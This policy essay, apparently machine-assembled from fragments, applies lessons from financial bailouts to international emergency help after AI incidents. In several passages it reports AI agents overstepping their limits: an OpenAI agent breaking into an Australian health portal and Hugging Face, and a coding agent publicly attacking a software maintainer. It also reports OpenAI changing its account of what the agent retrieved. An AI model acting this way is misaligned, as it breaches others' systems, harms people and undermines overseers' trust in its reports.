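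In August 1998 the IMF and the major governments let Russia default, although many investors had thought it too important to fail. *Moral Hazard and International Crisis Lending* (Dell'Ariccia, Zettelmeyer and Schnabel, 2002) treats this as a sign to investors that future rescues had become less likely. It compares the spreads of 18 emerging economies in the first half of 1998 with those from April 1999 to December 2000, leaving out the turmoil in between. Spreads rose, differed more between countries and followed each country's economic condition more closely. All three changes fit the idea that investors had been relying on rescues. The published version, *How Do Official Bailouts Affect the Risk of Investing in Emerging Markets?* (Dell'Ariccia, Schnabel and Zettelmeyer, 2006), emphasises the wider differences between countries.

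However, investors may have changed their minds about the danger of default rather than about the IMF. Economists call this the wake-up call explanation, and it predicts much the same pattern.

When Lee and Shin re-examined the results, they also found them less clear. Most links between spreads and economic conditions strengthened after the default, but not always by a statistically significant amount. Some ran in an implausible direction. For example, countries with larger trade and income surpluses seemed to pay more to borrow.

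They then predicted how much the IMF would lend to 16 of the countries, based on each country's economy and its political ties to the Fund and the Fund's main shareholders. Investors paid less attention to risk in countries with larger predicted loans, both before and after Russia's default. This suggests that moral hazard is greatest where a rescue is most likely. But South Korea ranked last of the 16 in predicted lending, although the IMF had rescued it in 1997, so the predictions may be a poor guide to what investors expected.

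*Identifying the Role of Moral Hazard in International Financial Markets* (Kamin, 2002) found that moral hazard had little effect. Kamin used the years before 1995 as a benchmark free of moral hazard, because very large IMF rescues began with Mexico that year. Spreads averaged about 7 percentage points from 1992 to November 1994 and were lower than that only between about mid-1996 and July 1998. After Russia's default, they stayed at or above the old level until the data ended in late 2001, even though the IMF continued to make very large loans. After allowing for creditworthiness, Kamin also found that countries more likely to be rescued did not pay lower spreads or attract more capital.

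The benchmark covers less than three years, and other influences on spreads changed later. Still, if the IMF did make investors reckless, the effect seems to have lasted only about two years.

Bank share prices provide more support for the moral hazard argument. Haldane and Scheibe (2004), in *IMF lending and creditor moral hazard*, studied British banks during IMF rescues from Mexico in 1995 to Brazil in 2002. After adjusting for movements in the overall stock market, they found that the banks' shares rose by more than 1 per cent in several cases. The gains were larger when the IMF lent more and when a bank had more money in emerging markets. This shows that rescues made the banks richer and so gave them a reason to take more risk, but Haldane and Scheibe did not measure whether the banks did so.

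There is reasonable evidence of some moral hazard among investors in the late 1990s, but only weak evidence that it was large or lasting. None of these studies of spreads or share prices shows directly that governments took less care. For AI, a more direct test would be whether hospitals with access to a provider spend less on backups, or whether their insurers start to charge them more.

### When milder crises outweigh the hazard

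A lender of last resort can leave people better off even if banks take more risk. *A Quantitative Model of International Lending of Last Resort* (Gete and Melkadze, 2019) models a small country whose banks borrow abroad. In a crisis, the lender finances 10.8 per cent of the banks' debt, a share taken from records of past crises. The banks know this, so they borrow more in ordinary times.

Even so, crises become milder and slightly rarer. Household spending falls by about half a percentage point less in a typical crisis. At the worst point, having a lender is worth as much to households as a permanent 0.21 per cent increase in spending. The average gain over good and bad times is only 0.008 per cent, because crises are rare. For a household that spends $20,000 a year, these gains equal $42 a year at the worst point and $1.60 on average.

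In the model, emergency loans interrupt a spiral in which falling asset prices weaken banks, and weaker banks lend less and push prices down further. Help with an AI incident would have a similar advantage only if it stopped the harm from spreading. The model also assumes that the lender always keeps its promise, but real lenders often leave it unclear what they will do.

### From Bear Stearns to Lehman

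Russia's default led to another rescue within weeks. Long-Term Capital Management, an American investment fund, lost $4.4 billion in the month after the default, and the Federal Reserve feared that its collapse would bring down others. The Fed persuaded 14 banks and securities firms to put $3.6 billion into the fund. The rescue used no public money, but some observers warned that large firms outside banking would now expect the Fed's support, according to a staff report for the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC), *Governmental Rescues of "Too-Big-to-Fail" Financial Institutions* (2010).

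Ten years later, the Fed lent public money to save such a firm. In March 2008 the investment bank Bear Stearns used up almost all its cash in four days. It reportedly traded with about 5,000 other firms, and Fed chairman Ben Bernanke argued that its sudden failure would have cast doubt on many of them. The Fed lent $29 billion to help JPMorgan Chase take it over, and JPMorgan agreed to bear the first $1 billion of losses on the assets behind the loan. Bear's shareholders received $10 for shares that had been worth about $32 just before the deal, but its lenders escaped a default. According to the FCIC, some investors and lenders thought the rescue had set a precedent.

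When Lehman Brothers got into trouble next, officials worried among themselves about repeating the Bear rescue. One wrote that it would be a "horrible precedent" for the Fed to take another stake in a failing firm. On 10 September, officials at the New York Fed planned a meeting with the heads of the big banks. They would decide beforehand how much the Fed was willing to finance, but would not tell the bankers. The FCIC's *September 2008* quotes this plan and reports that two days later the Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, told the bankers there would be "not a penny" of government money.

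The tough line may have partly worked. *Too Big to Fail* (Baxter, 2010), testimony by the New York Fed's chief lawyer, describes how the banks agreed to finance about $30 billion of Lehman's hard-to-sell assets so that another bank could buy the rest. But the only remaining buyer, the British bank Barclays, could not guarantee Lehman's trades without a shareholder vote, and British authorities would not waive the rule. Britain's finance minister later said he had blocked the deal because British taxpayers might have had to cover an American bank's losses. Lehman filed for bankruptcy on 15 September.

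The government had kept its word about Lehman, but the next day the Fed agreed to rescue the large American insurer AIG with a loan of up to $85 billion. Baxter explains that AIG could offer sound insurance businesses as collateral, while Lehman did not have enough collateral to secure the guarantee it needed. This may be a good legal reason, but few of the firms that traded with Lehman and AIG could have predicted it.

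It is harder to establish whether Lehman took less care because it expected a rescue. Baxter testified that Lehman's chief executive and a senior board member denied expecting one. But Baxter also told the FCIC that Lehman's people "kept thinking" taxpayers would save them, and that this was not a crazy belief after the Bear Stearns rescue. Both accounts could be true if they describe different times. Lehman did raise capital and improve its cash position after March, but not by enough.

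A former FCIC member argued in Fortune (2015) that rescuing Bear was the original mistake, because it led markets to expect more rescues and so turned Lehman's failure into a panic. But letting Bear fail might only have brought the panic forward by six months, roughly what Fed officials feared in March 2008. The FCIC's *Conclusions of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission* instead blamed the inconsistency of saving Bear, refusing Lehman and then saving AIG, which it found had increased uncertainty and panic.

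An AI provider that had promised to refuse careless users would face the same pressure to give in. In the example, refusing the hospital group after an incident would save the provider $30 million but cost the group another $50 million, and patients would be among those asking for help. Each rescue would also affect the next request. OpenAI gave Australia a free technical briefing after the Medicare breach, and the next government in that position will probably ask for at least as much.

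### Deliberate vagueness

Some central banks have tried to limit moral hazard by not saying in advance whom they will rescue, a policy known as constructive ambiguity. Borrowers who cannot be sure of help have a reason to stay careful, and the central bank can still lend when a failure would be disastrous.

In the example, suppose the provider helps for free but turns away some requests at random. The hospital group takes care only if it thinks the chance of refusal is above one in three. At that rate, the total cost is about $7.5 million a year. This is less than with no provider but more than if the provider charged for help, because it also turns away careful users. If the group wrongly believes that help is almost certain, it stops taking care and the total rises to about $8.7 million, so a vague policy can cost more than having no provider.

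An unclear policy also favours the well connected. Lee and Shin's results suggest that investors guessed which countries the IMF would favour and worried less about those countries' risks. An unclear policy on AI incidents might reassure a close ally of the provider enough to make it careless, while leaving a poorer country unsure whether to ask for help at all.

Governments also prepare less well when they do not know whether help will come. They cannot sensibly decide how many specialists to employ, and they will have little reason to agree on access to records or legal protection for visiting staff. Bernanke came to favour clear rules as a way to deal with moral hazard too. According to American Banker, he told colleagues on 15–16 September 2008 that, ideally, a structure set up before a crisis would make clear when and on what terms the government would step in.

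Secrecy about the amount of help is easier to defend than secrecy about whether help will come. The New York Fed hid how much it might pay so that private banks would contribute more. A state providing help after an AI incident could likewise hide how much it might pay when negotiating with a developer over the bill, provided its specialists were already at work.

### Why refusal can punish the wrong country

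Refusing help can also harm countries that had no part in the carelessness. Fischer (1999) pointed out in *On the Need for an International Lender of Last Resort* that Mexico's 1994 crisis spread to other Latin American countries, and that Russia's 1998 crisis spread to Latin America and eastern Europe. People in those countries had no say in Mexican or Russian policy.

Suppose an incident at the hospital group would also cause $40 million of harm abroad unless the provider stepped in. Without a provider, the group takes care, and the expected total is $9.6 million a year. With free help, the group stops taking care, but the total falls to $8 million if the help prevents all the harm abroad. The provider is then worth having despite the moral hazard. If the help arrives late and prevents only half of that harm, the total is $10 million, and other countries could be worse off than with no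 provider, because incidents are more frequent and each one still harms them.

Awkwardly, this reply gives the best claim to help to the systems most likely to cause trouble abroad. A developer whose agent runs in a hundred countries could be surer of a rescue than one with a few local customers, much as Bear's thousands of trading partners made the Fed reluctant to let it fail. But the provider can protect the patients without protecting the developer, by stopping the harm first and then billing the company.

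### Making the careless party pay

In the hospital case, the company in B should pay to the extent that its carelessness caused the incident. Charging it only for the help would not be enough. If the company could prevent incidents by spending $4 million on care, a $30 million bill after each one would justify spending only $1.8 million. An incident would have to cost the company about $67 million to make the care worthwhile, so it would have to pay for the help and at least $37 million of the $50 million of remaining harm.

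Liability, the legal duty to compensate victims, can supply the rest. But free help can undo the effect of a good liability law unless the provider can recover its costs. If the company were liable for the whole $100 million of harm, it would take care. If a provider stepped in for free and halved the harm, the company would owe only $50 million and would stop taking care.

Country A would have difficulty collecting the money because its courts cannot seize assets in B. It would need B's agreement to enforce the judgments, or it could require foreign developers to carry insurance before selling in its market. Insurance would also help with small companies. A firm worth $40 million cannot lose more than that, which in the example is too little to make it careful. An insurer could charge careless firms more, but only if it could tell which ones they were.

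A developer that expects a large bill may also keep quiet about an incident, and it often holds the records that would reveal its role. A discount for prompt reporting could encourage disclosure, but in the example, where the full bill is $80 million, a discount of more than about $13 million would make carelessness profitable again. Adding a penalty for concealment avoids this problem, though investigators would sometimes have to uncover the incident without the company's help.

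The hospitals should usually bear some of the loss as well, because they were responsible for fixing the flaw in their booking system. If the developer compensated them in full regardless of what they had done, they would have less reason to fix the next flaw. A court could reduce their compensation if they had ignored a known flaw.

Minimum safeguards suit organisations that deploy AI better than they suit foreign developers. The provider could offer free help only to hospitals that limited their agents' permissions and kept a manual backup. In the example, a careful group would then expect to pay $6 million a year, and a careless one would expect to pay more if it thought the chance of refusal was at least one in five. The provider could therefore make some exceptions, and careful groups would always get help. But it would have to check the safeguards before an incident, and it could not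 refuse a careless hospital if the fault was about to spread.

It could still impose consequences afterwards, as Kelly and colleagues recommend for bank rescues. When the American deposit insurer rescued First Pennsylvania Bank in 1980, it replaced most of the senior executives and directors. An AI provider would have no such power over a hospital or a developer, but the regulators in A and B might. They could require repairs before the agent went back into service.

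Published reviews would make all these remedies easier to use. A review could establish what the developer and the hospitals had failed to do, what the help cost, and why the provider agreed to give it. Courts and insurers could use the findings, and the next government to ask for help would know what terms to expect. The provider should publish the technical facts within weeks, because other hospitals may have the same flaw, and leave questions of blame for a later report. However, fuller disclosure would make it harder for a provider that had bluffed about its willingness to pay to bluff again.

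## Who would raise the alarm and who would respond

Before a country can ask for help with an AI incident, someone has to notice it and judge it serious enough to involve other countries. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about such incidents, but they did not promise to help each other, or anyone else, stop one.

### Eight criteria for an international response

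Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, set out eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response. An official or a company would work through them in order:

1. AI causation: did an AI system help to cause the incident, and how sure is the assessor?
2. Scope: does existing law exclude this kind of incident, as many laws exclude military uses?
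3. Immediate escalation: did a model help someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal a model's weights, or did a developer lose control of its model?
4. Pattern: does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, the assessor judges them together.
5. Harm: what kind of harm has occurred, and does it reach level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic) on a five-level scale?
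6. Cross-border spread: does containing the incident require other countries to act?
7. Irreversible harm: would permanent damage in one country have effects in others?
8. Near miss: did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a fault that other systems or countries share?

There are three possible outcomes. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate. It applies if the incident meets the criterion for immediate escalation, or if it crosses borders and the harm is at least level 4. "Alert" means other countries should share information or offer support. It covers near misses and cross-border incidents that have not done severe harm. "Discard" means no international response is needed.

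The researchers copied the criterion for immediate escalation from a World Health Organization rule that requires a country to report even a single case of smallpox. They left out intent because an assessor can rarely establish it in the first hours. The criteria therefore suit the hospital case better than the UN's cyber norm on assistance does, because that norm covers only malicious acts.

Even so, they might underrate the hospital case. At noon on the first day, Country A has thousands of cancelled appointments but no known deaths or injuries, so the harm is probably below level 4 and the outcome is "alert". Yet only Countries B and C can stop the agent, and if they wait until patients have died, they will miss the hours when a shutdown would help most. When harm is growing quickly and only foreign action can stop it, the outcome should probably be "escalate" even below level 4.

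### What the test on ten incidents missed

Gomez and colleagues tested the criteria on ten real incidents, asking what an assessor could have known at each stage. They classified five as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". The criteria worked best on single, severe events where AI had a clear role, such as an espionage campaign in which hackers linked to China used Anthropic's Claude Code against critical infrastructure in several countries.

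One of the discarded cases was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which Indian authorities broke up. It failed the first criterion because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. An early warning system that requires such confirmation may raise the alarm too late.

The severity scale also worked poorly for some harms. Grok produced about 6,700 nonconsensual sexual images an hour at its peak, and about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Both cases scored level 3 in several categories of harm and level 4 in none, and the scale cannot add scores across categories. The researchers still list both as "escalate" after grouping the individual events. They do not fully explain how the groups reached level 4, so both results seem to depend heavily on the assessors' judgement.

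Psychological harm from AI has no clear beginning or end. It always crosses borders, so an alarm triggered by cross-border harm would either sound constantly or not at all. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which expect some fraud and raise the alarm only when losses exceed a set level. AI companies would first have to agree on what to measure.

Gomez and Machado note in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that Russian influence campaigns left no signal in any developer's systems. Intelligence agencies and journalists found the campaigns, so whoever runs the alarm would also need contacts in those agencies and in the press.

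The test's biggest limitation is that all ten incidents were already public, so it shows how assessors might classify a known incident but not how many go unreported. Developers usually see the first signs of an incident but, as Gomez and colleagues point out, have the least incentive to report them. Current laws often let developers wait to report. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, requires them to report the theft of a model's weights only if it leads to death, injury or property damage, which they may never hear about.

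### The Medicare breach under the criteria

The break-in by OpenAI's agent at an Australian health statistics portal would probably have led to an alert.

| Criterion | Result for the Medicare breach |
|---|---|
| AI causation | Met: OpenAI confirmed that its agent had broken in |
| Scope | Not excluded |
| Immediate escalation | Unclear: the agent did something nobody had told it to do, but OpenAI could still switch it off |
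| Pattern | Probably met: OpenAI's models had also broken into Hugging Face |
| Harm | Below level 4: there is no evidence that the agent saw medical records |
| Cross-border spread | Partly met: Australia closed the portal itself but needed OpenAI to explain the agent's actions |
| Irreversible harm | Not met |
| Near miss | Met: a similar flaw on another server could have exposed private records |

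The outcome depends on what "losing control" of a model means. If it covers any agent that goes beyond its instructions, the Medicare breach should have gone straight to "escalate". But in one of the ten test cases, a coding agent researched and publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work. Gomez and colleagues classed that as a loss-of-control incident but gave it only an alert, so the Medicare breach would presumably get the same.

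An alert would have been about right, since Australia mainly needed information and a briefing. But Australia could not have applied the criteria before OpenAI reported the break-in, and only OpenAI knew enough about its other break-ins to look for a pattern. Good criteria would have saved time only if OpenAI had been required to apply them and report the result.

### The US–China incident channel

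Qin (2026) reports in *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* that Chinese and American officials held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of their trade talks. President Xi Jinping then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), the two countries would hold another exchange on AI's risks and benefits in November and set up "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents".

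*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House text, which is almost the same but refers to "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. The difference may be only one of wording, but it could matter if American officials decided that the channel was for the most advanced models and did not cover an appointment-booking agent.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has described the channel as a direct way for each government to alert the other to serious incidents involving its own models. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) calls it an emergency hotline and gives runaway agents as an example of the risks the two sides want to discuss.

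The US and Chinese governments have published very little about how the channel would work. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, published by EconoTimes on 17 November, reported that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel, which incidents would count, or what either side should do after a warning. The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested that the two sides start by sharing non-sensitive technical information.

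Chinese commentary lists much the same gaps. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, argues that China and the United States need to settle which incidents they must report, how quickly, what information they must share, and what happens if one of them fails to report.

The criterion for immediate escalation would be a natural place for the American and Chinese governments to start, because it is short and neither wants terrorists to have a biological weapon. Theft of model weights would be harder to include, since an American company that lost its weights might suspect Chinese hackers, and American officials would then hesitate to tell Beijing what they knew.

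The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected a November dialogue in Shenzhen to include an exchange of testing methods. It is unclear whether that dialogue took place, but Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI risks. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC they had agreed on "minimum guardrails" but had not defined them.

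There seems to be no public record of a working session between officials, as distinct from a meeting between presidents, or of the channel opening. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as set for November.

Even a working channel between the United States and China would carry only warnings. Suppose Country B is the United States and Country A is Indonesia. American officials could fully comply with the agreement by telling China about the faulty agent, without telling Indonesia. If Country A were China, it would hear about the agent sooner, but it would still have no right to the company's records and no promise that anyone would switch the agent off.

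### Who could provide the help

A provider must be able and willing to help, and the affected state must be willing to let it in. The ratings below are judgements based on each candidate's behaviour so far and what it controls.

| Possible provider | Capacity | Willingness | Acceptability to the affected state |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Very high for American models | High for close allies, uncertain for others | High among allies, mixed elsewhere |
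| China | High for services in China, lower for open-weight copies abroad | Probably highest for countries that use its models | Low among American allies |
| Group of national AI institutes | Skilled but small teams, with no power over developers | Fairly high if their governments agree | High if the state can choose who comes |
| European Union | Can demand documents from developers that sell there | High for members, limited for others | High in most countries |
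| UN body | Can pass on requests but holds no records | High if members give it the job | Very high |
| Developers | Hold the records and can stop models on their own systems | Depends on publicity and liability | High for repairs, low as the only investigator |

The United States could do the most, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all subject to its courts. If one of them refused to hand over activity records, an American order would be the surest way to get them. It is unclear whether the government would issue one to help a foreign country. Trump said in Shenzhen that he would not allow strong regulation that sought to control AI. He might be willing to send engineers abroad but reluctant to force a company to open its files to foreigners.

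China could help countries that the United States neglects, as it does with its swap lines. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, describes Beijing as courting other countries with open-source AI. But relying on open-source AI limits the help China can give. When a hospital runs a Chinese open-weight model on its own servers, the hospital has the activity records and the Chinese developer cannot switch the model off. The developer could still explain how the model behaves and suggest a repair.

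National AI institutes have staff who can read activity records and test a model's behaviour. Institutes from nine countries and the EU formed an international network in November 2024. Its first members included Kenya and Singapore as well as Britain and the United States, so an affected state could ask for experts from a country it trusted. China was not a member. The institutes would still need the developer's consent, or an order from the developer's home state, to see the records.

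Unusually, the EU can make demands of companies based elsewhere. Under its AI Act, the AI Office can require documents from any developer that sells a general-purpose model in the EU, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue. The Act also lets the EU share confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed a secrecy agreement, which Country A could do before any incident. But the EU could not demand much about a product that the developer had never sold there. The EU's Cybersecurity Reserve is also open to only a few non-members.

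A UN office would have almost nothing to lend, but more countries would trust it to handle a request. It could keep a list of authorised officials, check that a call from Country A was genuine, and pass it to B and C within the hour. The International Atomic Energy Agency already does this for nuclear accidents. The main obstacle would be American opposition. In September 2025 a White House official told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. The United States might find it easier to accept an office that only forwarded requests, because such an office would have no control over AI.

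Developers would have to take part in any response. In the hospital case, the company in B could stop the agent before a government team had even left. But OpenAI changed its account of whether its agent had retrieved passwords, which shows why an affected state should not rely on the developer alone. Experts from a trusted institute could read the company's records and check its explanation.

### Kindleberger's case for a single leader

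If several providers share the work, each might wait for another to act. The American economic historian Charles Kindleberger thought that the world economy had this problem and that only one leading state could solve it. In *The World in Depression* (1973), he argued that the slump of the 1930s was so deep and long because Britain could no longer stabilise the world economy and the United States was not yet willing to. Every country gains from stability whether or not it helps pay for it, so most prefer to let others pay. A very large country may gain enough to bear the cost alone.

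One of Kindleberger's examples was the collapse of Austria's largest bank, the Creditanstalt, which revealed heavy losses on 11 May 1931. Other countries' central banks took until the end of the month to arrange a loan of 100 million schillings, which was used up within days. A second loan stalled because France wanted Austria to give up a planned customs union with Germany. The Bank of England eventually lent 150 million schillings alone, but the panic spread, and in July the German government had to close the country's banks. In an AI emergency, the records could arrive just as late if several governments had to agree on terms first.

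The economic historian Barry Eichengreen objected that even Britain at its strongest had not managed alone. When Barings, a London bank, nearly failed in 1890, the Bank of England borrowed £3 million in gold from the Bank of France. Two political scientists, Robert Keohane and Duncan Snidal, raised other objections. Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that countries can go on cooperating after a leader declines, because institutions inform them about each other and leave them worse off if they break promises. Snidal added that a few large states may be enough, and that a dominant one may make weaker states pay for the order it provides. History cannot settle the argument, because the modern world economy has had only two such leaders.

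For AI, Snidal's small group seems more realistic than a single leader. The Federal Reserve can create dollars for any country, but the United States cannot order a Chinese company to release its records or order a data centre in Singapore to shut down its servers. The states with the most important developers and data centres could together cover most cases. Kindleberger's argument for a single leader still applies to incidents involving American models, because no group of other countries could fully replace the United States if it refused to help.

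### The proposals and declarations of 2026

Most plans that governments and researchers proposed in 2026 are about preventing or reporting incidents. The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which the leaders of 21 countries issued in September, deals with testing and oversight. An international oversight body could later handle requests for help, but it would have little authority over the leading developers while the United States and China stayed out.

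Britain's plan is newer and less developed. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Emergency help is not on the list, but the disclosure rules could help affected states a good deal if they shortened delays like the one before OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach. The compact could include China and the United States, which belong to the G20 but were missing from the September call, though it might have to be weaker to get their agreement.

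Chatham House focuses more on bringing states together once a crisis has begun, through protocols that existing bodies would prepare beforehand. In the hospital case, a protocol could put officials from A, B and C on the same call by early afternoon, though B could still refuse.

The Future Society treats preparing for AI crises as a separate task alongside preventing them. Its work with Gomez is mainly about recognising an emergency. Gomez and Machado want governments to start by agreeing on definitions and finding out who holds which data. An "alert" under the eight criteria can mean that a country needs practical support, but the criteria do not specify who would provide it.

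Only two of the plans come close to providing assistance. In the Paris Call, developers promised to be able to shut down their own models, but an affected state has no right to make them do it. The Rapid Response Network of national institutes proposed in Just Security would be the closest thing to a provider of emergency help if governments set it up, but it would have no power to obtain records.

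### The case for a standing institution

Supporters of a standing provider first have to show that countries will need it often enough. The ten test incidents offer little support for this. Visiting specialists would probably not have ended any of the five classed as "escalate" much sooner. Anthropic detected and disrupted the espionage campaign itself, and governments that objected to Grok's images were held back more by a lack of power over xAI than by a lack of engineers. Australia also managed its part of the Medicare repair alone.

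Past incidents are a poor guide, however, because companies have only recently begun to let large numbers of agents act on other people's systems. A provider could also use quiet periods for preparation, as the EU's Reserve does. Even so, the incidents so far give more reason to arrange access to records in advance than to keep a large team on call.

A provider would also need developers to show outsiders how their systems behaved. There are serious reasons to keep those records secret, since they could reveal training methods or describe how an agent broke into a server precisely enough for someone to repeat the attack. A developer would be especially nervous if the affected state had its own AI companies.

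But many investigations need much less than the whole model. In the hospital case, specialists would mainly want one day of activity records and the agent's instructions. They could read these at the company's offices and send A only their findings. If investigators had to replay the incident, the company would also have to lend a copy of the model, perhaps to an institute in its home state, which A would then have to trust.

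The case for one worldwide institution also assumes that rival powers would work through it, and recent events give little reason to expect this. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent also called Chinese models "dangerous". If American officials asked for the urgent shutdown of a Chinese company's servers, Beijing might well suspect an attempt to hold back a competitor.

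Rivals have agreed on emergency help before. The United States and the Soviet Union both signed the nuclear Assistance Convention in September 1986, though it lets members refuse requests. A provider also does not need every power to join. Country A needs the cooperation of its agent's home and host states, and it matters little to A whether those states would help each other. Rivalry is therefore a strong objection to a single worldwide provider, but less so to separate American and Chinese arrangements. Countries that used models from both countries would have to join both arrangements, which could be awkward if either power demanded loyalty in return.

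Suppose a provider employs 30 specialists at $600,000 a year each and spends another $6 million a year on a duty office and drills, for a total of $24 million a year. If it ends a serious incident two days sooner and each day of the incident costs $60 million, it saves $120 million. It would pay for itself if countries needed it at least once every five years.

Even without a provider, governments could hire specialists on the day of an incident. If those specialists ended it one day sooner, the provider would save only another $60 million, and it would justify its cost only if countries needed it at least once every two and a half years. A cheaper alternative would be to sign agreements in advance on access to records, secrecy and legal protection, so that hired specialists could start a day earlier. If this cost $4 million a year and also saved $60 million per emergency, one emergency every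 15 years would justify it.

These figures are invented. The agreements would be less useful if good specialists were already busy when they were called, so a small permanent staff might be worth having even if a full team is not. Agreements also go out of date, so the $4 million would have to cover regular drills to test them.
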